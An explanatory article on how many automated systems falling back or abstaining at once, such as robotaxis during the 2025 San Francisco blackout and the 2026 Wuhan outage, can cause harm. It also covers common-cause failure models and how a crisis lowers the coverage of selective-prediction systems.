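# Simultaneous fallback of AI systems in emergencies

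## Why a safe stop for one system can be unsafe for many

Automated systems commonly stop, refuse, or hand the task to a person when they cannot determine what to do. For example, a driverless car pulls over, a diagnostic program returns no answer, or a protective relay disconnects a generator. This fallback guards against a wrong action by that one system. Simultaneous fallback occurs when many systems fall back within the same short period. It matters most in services people need during an emergency.

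Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the clearest example. When one stops in a lane with its hazard lights on, drivers can steer around it until someone moves it. When several hundred stop together, they also fill the lanes drivers would use to get around them, block buses and ambulances, and all wait for the same small staff. Something similar happened in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis stopped mid-ride across the city (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). An earthquake or a fire could be worse, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of stopped cars getting in the way of emergency responders. Far fewer cars can block narrow streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 case in which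 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked access to streets.

### Abstention, fallback and the safe state

Abstention is when a system declines to give an output or act because its confidence is low or the situation is outside its limits. Fallback is the reduced or substitute behavior it switches to when it leaves normal operation. For example, a robotaxi might abstain from entering a junction, and its fallback would be to wait at the stop line and call a remote worker.

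When a road vehicle has to end a trip as a fallback, the action it takes, such as pulling onto the shoulder or braking in the lane, is called the minimal-risk maneuver. The state in which that action leaves the vehicle is the minimal-risk condition. SAE J3016, the main industry standard for terms in automated driving, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). The only harm this definition mentions is a crash. The British standards body's entry for the same term, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), refers to "a collision or other loss", which could include harm from an ambulance arriving late.

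*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. The paper assumes that society accepts risk below some threshold and regards a system as unsafe above it.

Their taxonomy sorts designs by what happens after a fault or combination of faults $f$. Each design first gets a score, $o(f)$, which is 1 if the system keeps a safe state and still provides its service, 0 if it keeps a safe state but gives up the service, and −1 if it cannot keep a safe state. If the score is 1, a further test compares the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance, $p_{nom}$, that a fault-free system should reach.

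A fail-safe system scores 0. Stolte and colleagues give the example of Safe Halt, an emergency-stop function from a German research project. The normal driving software continually sends Safe Halt an emergency path with a speed limit along it. If that software fails, Safe Halt follows the path to a standstill, using a separate obstacle detector to brake for anything in the way.

A fail-degraded system scores 1 with $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$. For example, many combustion engines have a limp-home mode that lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

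A fail-operational system scores 1, with $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$, so nobody relying on it has to adjust. For example, an electronic steering system might have two motors, A and B, where B alone can supply all the torque the car needs. If A develops a fault and drops to zero torque, the car steers as before.

Work outside the taxonomy uses these terms more loosely. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) applies "fail-operational" to systems that keep running with reduced performance, which Stolte and colleagues would class as fail-degraded.

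In the steering example, motor A is fail-safe on its own because it shuts off and goes limp after a fault. That is harmless only because motor B is still working. If B is too weak to cover the full steering range, the car as a whole is only fail-degraded. If the same event shuts down both motors, the car cannot steer, even though each motor has done exactly what its designers intended.

For this reason Stolte and colleagues apply the labels to particular fault combinations, and no system is fail-safe in general. They add that automotive engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, $|f| = 1$, and that a label assigned under this assumption guarantees nothing about two faults together. Their examples go no higher than the vehicle, but the definitions work at any level, so one can treat a city's street network as the system and each stopped car as a fault in it. The network tolerates a single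 stopped car, but three hundred are a combination of faults that perhaps nobody has examined.

The terms fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational describe responses to faults, and a robotaxi that hesitates at a dark traffic light is not faulty. The terms therefore apply to abstention only by extension, although Stolte and colleagues intend their definition of a safe state to cover such cases too.

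### The least risky state can still be too risky

A minimal-risk condition requires only that stopping be less risky than continuing, while a safe state requires the risk after stopping to be at or below an accepted threshold. When both options are bad, the risk in a minimal-risk condition can still exceed that threshold, so the condition may not be a safe state, as Stolte and colleagues point out. One draft standard they examined, ISO/DIS 21448, equates the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them.

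Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what happens after the maneuver, a stage for which they found almost no rules. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might make such a stop and traced decision trees for five of them. Stopping in a motorway lane may be the least bad option, but few people would call it safe. A stop on the shoulder can become unsafe later as traffic changes around it. In some cases, the remote operator can only leave the car where it is or move it, and both carry unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all in places where its stop could not end acceptably. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith similarly asks for a "floor" under the definition of the minimal-risk condition, so that not every standstill qualifies.

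Whether a stop meets the threshold depends on other people. A car at the roadside is safe if the drivers behind it notice it and go around. Stolte and colleagues therefore hold that judging whether a state is safe requires considering the neighboring systems that may have to adapt.

### Safety analysis looks at one vehicle

Engineers seldom extend that judgment beyond a single car. Contingency planning, the part of control engineering that prepares vehicles for sensor failures and surprises from other drivers, centers on one "ego" vehicle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the field's common problem into one formula: find the lowest-cost driving policy that keeps the ego vehicle inside its set of safe states with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated risk. Other road users enter as hazards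 to the ego vehicle, and the safety constraint has no term for how the ego vehicle's stop affects them.

Kröger and Brettin also consider only single private cars, and note at the end that a road shoulder may not have room for several. Tandon and colleagues point out more generally that a minimal-risk stop depends on surroundings that can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

Kröger and Brettin cite research on "concerted" maneuvers, in which several vehicles cooperate. They also cite a proposal to judge stops by a combination of how often they happen, how risky the stopped position is, and how quickly someone resolves them. An event that triggers stops in many vehicles can worsen all three at the same time.

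Let $H(n)$ be the harm from $n$ simultaneous stops. If the stops do not interact, an analyst can estimate $H(1)$ by studying one vehicle and multiply to get the harm for a fleet, $n \times H(1)$. But stops can interact. On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open and only delays traffic, while a second car stopped beside it closes the street. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator whose procedures treat every car as independent. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) asked regulators for emergency-planning requirements that grow with the fleet, on the grounds that systemic risk grows with the number of vehicles.

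### The claim: three conditions

The claim to test is that simultaneous fallback adds its own harm to that of the event that triggered it when people need the service at that moment, the systems share a trigger, and no substitute is available.

The harm is smaller when any one of these conditions is absent. A fleet that shuts down in its depot at four in the morning inconveniences almost nobody. Stops without a common cause are spread over the day, so a small staff can clear each one before the next. Where idle human drivers, spare machines or waiting operators can take over, the stop causes only a short delay.

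The third condition is easy to misjudge because a substitute may exist but be unavailable. The emergency that triggers the stops also occupies the people who would normally cover for the stopped systems. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers were handling far more calls than usual. They also spent long stretches on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to SFMTA, and firefighters had to move cars.

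This can happen without a defect in any one system. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out, and wait for the answer as a precaution. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", a lack of capacity to help so many cars at once. Waymo said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the confirmation process dated from early deployment and needed refining for the present scale. So a rule that suited a small fleet could become unsuitable as the fleet grew, even if the cars themselves did not change.

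A car that works as designed may still be badly designed. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as level 4, the class of vehicles that can reach a minimal-risk condition without human help. On that view, the design was already wrong before the mass stop exposed it. Poor design and too many cars stopping at once can both be part of the problem, but the first calls for a better stopping place for each car and the second for a limit on how many cars stop.

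Systems that act wrongly are a separate problem. Tandon and colleagues' list includes testimony at a California hearing that driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Even one car doing this is dangerous, so a test with one car could reveal the fault, whereas the danger of a mass stop can go undetected in every single-vehicle test. Automotive safety has a category for harm from systems that perform as specified, "safety of the intended functionality", which Vyas and Xu describe as covering sensor limits and unexpected conditions. The category could in principle include fleet-wide effects, but it usually concerns what one vehicle fails to perceive or handle.

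Robotaxis are an imperfect guide to other AI systems because they can block streets when they stop, while a language model that declines to answer or a triage program that refers every patient to a nurse does not. But fallbacks can still create a queue. If one event makes every copy of the triage program abstain, all the cases go to the same nurses, who were probably already busy. The three conditions also apply in a clinic, but the size of the harm on the road is not evidence of its size there.

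### The case for stopping anyway

In a crisis, continuing may be worse than stopping. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) records a form of this argument from the online debate after the blackout, that machines should not be faulted for caution when human drivers behave chaotically at failed signals. The downed wires are one reason to doubt that moving is the better default. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) provides another. On July 4, 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, while one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

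A shared trigger can also make it dangerous for every car to keep driving. If smoke or a dead network impairs the driving decisions of a whole fleet, an order to continue produces many simultaneous wrong actions instead of many simultaneous stops. A fatal collision is irreversible, while a blocked lane can be cleared, though the delay may matter a great deal to someone in an ambulance.

Stops are also predictable and easier to verify. An engineer can calculate a braking distance and check that a path is clear. It is much harder to show that a car will act sensibly in a situation its designers never imagined. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers in their field typically handle physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely heavily on empirical testing for unfamiliar situations. Once a car has stopped, moving it somewhere better is also difficult. Kröger and Brettin warn that a remote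 operator who tries to move a faulty car may lose the connection halfway, or the car may swerve into a faster lane.

These arguments are good, and they concern $R_{go}$, which critics of mass stops tend to leave out. Tandon and colleagues mostly collected incidents in which stopping caused trouble, so their list cannot show how many collisions stopping prevented. The guarantees on the other side are also incomplete, because a proof that a car will halt without hitting anything does not show whether an ambulance can get past three hundred halted cars. Settling the disagreement requires comparing the harm from $n$ systems stopping with the harm from the same $n$ systems continuing under the same trigger. Neither side has made this comparison, and the result may differ between triggers. For example, Waymo has since moved toward having its cars proceed more decisively at dark traffic signals,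 which they could usually cross as four-way stops, but live wires across the road would give no such reason to continue.

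## What a mass stop costs: robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

To weigh stopping against continuing, we need some idea of how much harm a mass stop does, and most of the evidence comes from two events. On December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited at dark traffic signals for answers from remote staff who had fallen behind. On March 31, 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped in traffic after what police called a system failure. The San Francisco records are much better because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked what had happened, and Waymo and the city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied in writing.

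### San Francisco, hour by hour

The blackout began at 1:04 p.m. with an electrical flash and fire in a substation at 8th and Mission Streets. According to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an investigation for the utility PG&E, protective equipment cleared the first fault within 60 milliseconds, and about 14,000 customers lost power. The outage then grew to more than 120,000 customers. KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025) reported that it peaked at about 4 p.m., when PG&E deliberately cut the supply so that firefighters could work safely. Waymo told the CPUC that some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, an hour before the fire. Either those signals had failed for another reason or one of the times is wrong.

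Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so other units could get in. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars to their depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. Around the same time, city dispatchers started calling the company's hotline for first responders.

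The cars usually treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as a four-way stop, and only sometimes wait for a remote worker's confirmation before crossing, which helps explain why the main trouble came later. One stranded passenger told Fortune (2025) that many people were crossing the street because the lights were out, and that he thought the car did not know what to do.

Normally operators answer promptly and the wait does little harm. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars that had already reached a junction stayed there. Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At a city hearing in March, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director said that the cars had met more and more dark junctions as the evening went on.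 Nightfall, which comes shortly before 5 p.m. in late December, may also have contributed. Waymo's account suggests that the cars could still reach the operators, who could not keep up with the requests. Smith had speculated that a loss of wireless service might have cut the cars off from help.

The worst delays for the emergency services began soon afterwards. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late, according to SFMTA, which gave no details of the patient. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car completely blocked the avenue and held up another unit. At 5:32 and 5:37 the city sent robotaxi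 companies messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher who then phoned Waymo was still on hold at 5:53.

Waymo told the CPUC that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Press reports give later times. Mission Local (2025) quoted an announcement from shortly after 7 p.m., and The Independent's *Waymo suspends service in San Francisco after driverless cars cause traffic jams* put the halt at 8 p.m. Waymo may have given the time of its decision, while reporters gave the time they heard of it.

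The difference matters because the city received the most reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. If Waymo's time is right, the peak came after the suspension. This is plausible, since a suspension stops new rides but leaves the cars on the street. Waymo's incident-response manager told the hearing that the company had let riders finish their trips, then had the cars park and brought them back to the depots in waves.

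### How many cars stopped

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there, which the CPUC defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo at first withheld the number as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported, and released it three weeks later.

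Several accounts have since misreported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described over 1,500 stalled ones, but Waymo did not have that many cars in the area. The average was about 1.9 stops per car, and some cars may have stopped several times while others never did.

Whether streets close depends more on how many cars stand still at the same moment, which neither 829 nor 1,593 measures. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate. The average number of cars standing still equals the rate at which cars stop multiplied by the average length of a stop. Over 11 hours, 1,593 stops come to 2.4 a minute. If stops lasted ten minutes on average, about 24 cars were standing still at once, on average. If all the stops had happened between 5 and 8 p.m.,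 the average over those three hours would have been nearly 90. Ten minutes is only a guess, because Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, while a Waymo spokesperson told KQED there were 62. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, but the city documented at least four. The 96% figure does not account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving off counts the same as one that waited two minutes.

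### Separating the cars from the blackout

SFMTA identified 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's transit system, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The count is probably too low. Transit controllers described more blockages aloud than staff wrote down, because staff put running the service ahead of paperwork. Some bias may also run the other way, because 32 of the reports came through the city's non-emergency phone line, and residents who had seen videos of stalled robotaxis that evening may have been more willing to call.

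Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line. That is like losing one dispatcher for about half of those five hours, on a day when the city received 3,978 emergency calls instead of the usual 2,785.

Waymo disputes that the number of stops measures its effect on traffic. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals, and adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo also told the CPUC that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as erratic drivers, congested merges and stationary vehicles ahead. The objection is fair, because even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, roughly three-quarters of the crossings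 would have involved no two-minute wait. But a small share of failed crossings can still cause a jam if several cars stop in the same place, and Mission Local described groups of up to five Waymo cars stalled at the same corner.

SFMTA conceded that it is difficult to separate the effects of the outage from those of the stranded cars, and that the large majority of the emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis. The blackout itself jammed downtown streets and kept Muni trains out of the subway, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco PG&E customers start seeing power restored after massive outage*. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025) describes parking officers directing traffic in shifts, day and night, from Saturday to Monday. The Muni vehicle that lost 41 minutes would probably have lost some of that time even without the stranded cars. The evidence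 is stronger for the ambulance and the fire unit, because the city can identify a particular car in the way, although heavy traffic may have made it harder to drive around.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The cars had stopped in the middle of the road, some on major ring roads. Police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

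Wang spoke to a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer, and after about half an hour a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells the story of another passenger, who got through within seconds and walked away from the car.

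So many cars stopped on the same evening that a shared trigger is almost certain, but its nature is still unclear. The preliminary police finding was a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than suffered a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought a problem with the cloud connection or a flaw in the algorithms could have set off a "safe stop". A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, treats the lost connection as established but cites no official finding. In April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its conclusions. By early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, FintecDaily reported, although the service had returned to parts of the city in August.

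In Lu's account, the car pulled off the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system responded, so it could apparently still drive. This weakly suggests that the car was holding its position under a fallback rule, rather than that its driving software had broken down. It also suggests that the car could have reached a better stopping place sooner. Zhu argued that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside.

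### Stopping from uncertainty and stopping from system failure

In *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, Gioino (2026) called the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel to Wuhan. The two events looked similar from the street, but the two kinds of stop differ in where they happen, how quickly they build up and how they end.

When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car stops where the difficulty arises. In San Francisco this was often a junction, where other drivers were already slowing down. A system failure can stop a car anywhere, including on an elevated road where drivers don't expect a stationary vehicle, so the risk of a rear-end collision is higher. Under the scoring in Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy, a car waiting at a quiet junction may still be in a safe state and score 0, while a car left in a fast lane, where others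 may hit it, would probably score −1.

Uncertainty also spreads through a fleet gradually, because each car has to encounter the problem. Almost four hours passed between the substation fire and the surge in requests, and Waymo could have used that time to recall cars or bring in staff. A failure of a shared system can stop the whole fleet without that warning.

Remote workers in San Francisco could free cars one at a time, with one answer for each car. Repairing the shared system in Wuhan might have freed many cars at once, but until then passengers had to rely on police or staff reaching them by road. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, the same fault also cut off the usual way of helping them.

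The two can also merge. By the evening of the blackout, the backlog affected every car that requested confirmation, however easy the request was to answer, much as a fault in a shared server would. The Waymo cars that ran out of charge on July 4, 2026 had first been waiting in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). In a simpler case, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams. The company paused its service (Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

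### Counting the cost

Let $R_{stop}$ be the actual harm in an event, $R_{go}$ the harm if the same cars had kept driving, and $R_{absent}$ the harm if the same emergency had occurred with no robotaxis on the road. Then $R_{stop} - R_{go}$ is the harm added by the rule that made the cars stop, and $R_{stop} - R_{absent}$ is the harm added by having the fleet on the street. An engineer revising the fallback needs the first difference, while an operator deciding whether to recall the fleet early needs something closer to the second. SFMTA's comparison of 42 incidents with six doesn't measure either one, because the earlier Saturday had robotaxis but no blackout.

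Each subtraction covers four kinds of cost:

| Cost | What to measure | If the cars had driven on | If the cars had been absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct blockage | Delay to everyone held up on the road | Delay from the emergency, with robotaxis still in traffic | Delay from the emergency, with former robotaxi riders in other vehicles |
| Delayed emergency response | Minutes lost on each call, and how urgent it was | Ordinary delays, plus new calls from any robotaxi collisions | Ordinary delays |
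| Staff time diverted | Hours that dispatchers, firefighters and police spent on the cars | Time spent on driving errors and collisions | None |
| Service lost | Trips abandoned and passengers' time wasted | Most trips completed | No robotaxi trips to lose |

The number of stops is a poor measure of how much they blocked traffic. In San Francisco, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours of standing time. But a car stuck behind another stationary car may add no delay, and a single car on a transit route can delay dozens of people. If the Muni vehicle that was delayed 41 minutes was carrying 40 passengers, they lost about 27 hours in total.

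An analyst has to subtract from this total the delay that the dark traffic signals would have caused anyway. One way to estimate that delay is to compare bus journeys made in the same hour on blacked-out streets with and without a stopped robotaxi. The comparison will exaggerate the robotaxis' effect if they tend to stall where traffic is already worst.

Emergency delays are better counted individually than averaged over all road users, because a forty-minute delay could kill one patient and make little difference to another. Other ambulance journeys from the same evening could show how much of the delay to expect from the blackout alone.

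Staff time is more valuable in an emergency. On the day of the blackout, the fire department received 58% more calls than average, so a crew moving a car might have been needed elsewhere. With no robotaxis on the road, crews would not have lost this time, and the city's dispatchers would not have spent two and a half hours on the phone to Waymo.

The value of lost service depends heavily on what the stop is compared with. Fortune's passenger gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked the last couple of blocks home. Passengers in Wuhan lost up to two hours, and the city then had no Apollo Go service for about four months. All of this counts as a loss if the alternative is a fleet that kept driving. If the alternative is no fleet, the abandoned trips don't count as losses, and the trips that Waymo's cars completed during the blackout are a benefit to weigh against the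 other harms.

There is the least evidence about $R_{go}$, although Waymo should have some. Suppose $N$ cars requested confirmation, remote workers would have told a share $q$ of them not to cross, and a car crossing against this advice would crash with probability $c$ and cause average harm $L$. Waiting for answers then prevented harm of about $N \times q \times c \times L$. If the workers approved nearly every request, waiting added little safety. Waymo's later move to reduce such requests suggests that it came to consider many of them unnecessary, but the company has not published $q$ in its accounts of the blackout. In Wuhan, the relevant alternative may have been a short drive to the roadside, which would have been much less risky than finishing the trip.

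Direct blockage does not apply to a triage program, but the other three harms do. $R_{go}$ is also easier to measure for a triage program than for robotaxis. Before the program abstains, it can record the answer it would have given, and clinicians can later check how many withheld answers were wrong and how serious the errors would have been. For robotaxis, researchers can only simulate what would have happened if the cars had kept moving during a blackout.

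## Estimating how many systems will stop together

Operators usually know how often their systems stop on average. This average is a poor guide to how many will stop at once, because it is the same whether the stops are spread over the year or all fall on a few days.

If 1,000 systems each stop on 1% of days, independently of one another, the number that stop on a given day follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 3. More than 20 would stop on about one day every two years.

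Now suppose that 1% of days are crises, and that each system has a 60% chance of stopping on a crisis day. For the average to stay at 1%, the chance on other days must be about 0.4%, since $0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.004 \approx 0.01$. About 600 systems then stop on a crisis day and about 4 on any other day. A recovery team that can handle 20 stops a day would have spare capacity on 99 days in 100, but on a crisis day it could handle only about 1 in 30 of the stops.

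In this second fleet, one stop is evidence of a crisis. If one system has stopped, the chance that any given other system stops on the same day is about 36%, compared with 1% in the independent fleet. The correlation $\rho$ between two systems' stops is about 0.36.

A larger fleet doesn't average this away. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average of correlated quantities. Applied to the share of a fleet that stops on a given day, it reads

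$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{N} + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

where $N$ is the number of systems and $p$ is each one's average stop rate. The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays the same. For 1,000 systems, the standard deviation rises from about 3 stops in the independent fleet to about 59 in the other. Even 59 is misleading, because this fleet practically never has a day with 70 stops. It has days with about 4 and days with about 600.

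A short trial can easily miss the crisis days. Sixty days of testing have a 55% chance of including none, and real crises are easier to miss because they often last several days and so occur as fewer separate events. An operator whose trial missed them would estimate a stop rate of 0.4% and find no correlation between systems, because in this example the systems are independent on ordinary days.

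Even when ordinary data show a correlation between systems, it can be a misleading guide to how likely they are to fail together under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports a simulation of trading agents that different firms had trained on similar data. The correlation between the agents' positions was roughly the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk that they would lose money together (joint drawdown) rose from 39.2% to 79.3%.

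A day is also too long a period for counting robotaxi stops. If all 600 stops fell within three hours and each lasted ten minutes, then by Little's law an average of about 33 cars would be stopped at once during that time.

### Common-cause failure

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several components fail because of a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can defeat redundancy, and that the nuclear industry led the work on them, starting with guidance in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 1,000.

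The beta-factor model describes shared failures with a single number, $\beta$, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause. The remaining $1-\beta$ are independent. The model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software.

With $\beta = 0.6$, the fleet of 1,000 would stop completely on about two days a year, and about 4 systems would stop on every other day. The average is still 10 a day. A complete stop is plausible when every system needs the same server to run. It describes a blackout poorly, because only some cars encounter the blackout and many of those can handle it.

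The binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen also list, suits a blackout better. In that model, a shock occurs at some rate, and each component then fails with a fixed probability, as in the example with 600 stops. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use the more flexible alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models. These give separate weight to failures of two, three or more components, so analysts need records of how many components failed in each past event, and AI operators have few such records.

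The number of systems that stop is roughly $n \times e \times q$, where $n$ is the size of the fleet, $e$ is the share exposed to the trigger, and $q$ is the probability that an exposed system stops. During the San Francisco blackout, 829 of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars nationwide entered the affected area, so $e$ was about 0.28. Waymo has not published how many of them stopped, so nobody outside the company can calculate $q$. If a server that the whole fleet depends on fails, both $e$ and $q$ may be close to 1.

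### How AI systems decide to abstain

For a trigger that makes systems uncertain, $q$ depends on how they decide to abstain. The simplest method is a threshold. The system computes a risk score $r(x)$ for each input $x$ and answers only if the score is at or below a limit $\tau$. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, define two quantities for such a system:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[r(x) \le \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr[\text{answer is wrong} \mid r(x) \le \tau].$$

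In selective prediction, a system answers only when a case's score meets a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those answers. If the score ranks cases well, a stricter threshold lowers both. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) traces the approach to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

The accuracy a system gains by abstaining varies widely. Rubi and Katz trained models to answer only half of the cases in each of 18 tabular datasets. Compared with the error of a model that answered every case, the typical error fell by 58% on superconductor data but by only 9% on power plant data, and it rose on one dataset.

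A language model can abstain without an explicit threshold, for example by replying that it does not know. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) also counts partial abstention, such as an answer that follows a disclaimer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models without an explicit threshold still apply something like one. It put the same 1,000 answerable questions to models twice, the second time with an option to abstain. It then modeled the probability of abstaining as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, with controls for wording and topic, and concluded that confidence drives the choice.

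### How a crisis lowers coverage across a fleet

An operator usually sets the threshold using past data. Suppose a fleet's risk scores follow a normal distribution on ordinary days, each system faces one difficult decision a day, and the operator sets the threshold 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.4% of the systems then abstain each day.

An earthquake now covers the streets with debris. All the systems calculate their scores in the same way, so the unfamiliar scenes raise scores across the fleet, while the threshold stays the same. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, 5% of the systems abstain. The share is 26% for a rise of two standard deviations and 60% for a rise of 2.9, as on the crisis days above. Each system still sees a different street, which affects which systems abstain but has little effect on how many.

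Most systems make many decisions a day, so a much smaller fall in coverage is enough to stop many of them. Suppose a car might stop at any of 20 decisions a day, with the same independent chance each time. Its chance of stopping at least once during the day is 0.4% if coverage per decision is 99.98%, and 60% if coverage is 95.5%. A fall of less than five percentage points might look harmless in a test report, but it would stop most of the fleet at some point in the day.

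Measured falls in coverage can be much larger. Saeed and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 language models to choose between fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. They set thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered cases below 10%, then tested the models on nine kinds of changed input, including unfamiliar subjects and altered lists of options. With one scoring rule, the larger model's average coverage fell from 89.1% on familiar data to 55.8% on changed data, so its abstention rate quadrupled from about 11% to 44%. The smaller model's coverage fell from 58.8% to 37.9%.

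The required accuracy mattered as much as the change in inputs. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the permitted error rate to 5% and set the thresholds from familiar data alone, the smaller model answered none of the changed inputs and the larger one answered 1.4%, mainly because there were too few test cases to prove that any threshold met the target. Their full system refused even familiar inputs in five of six runs. A strict error limit set by a regulator or vendor could therefore make many systems abstain at once, even without a crisis.

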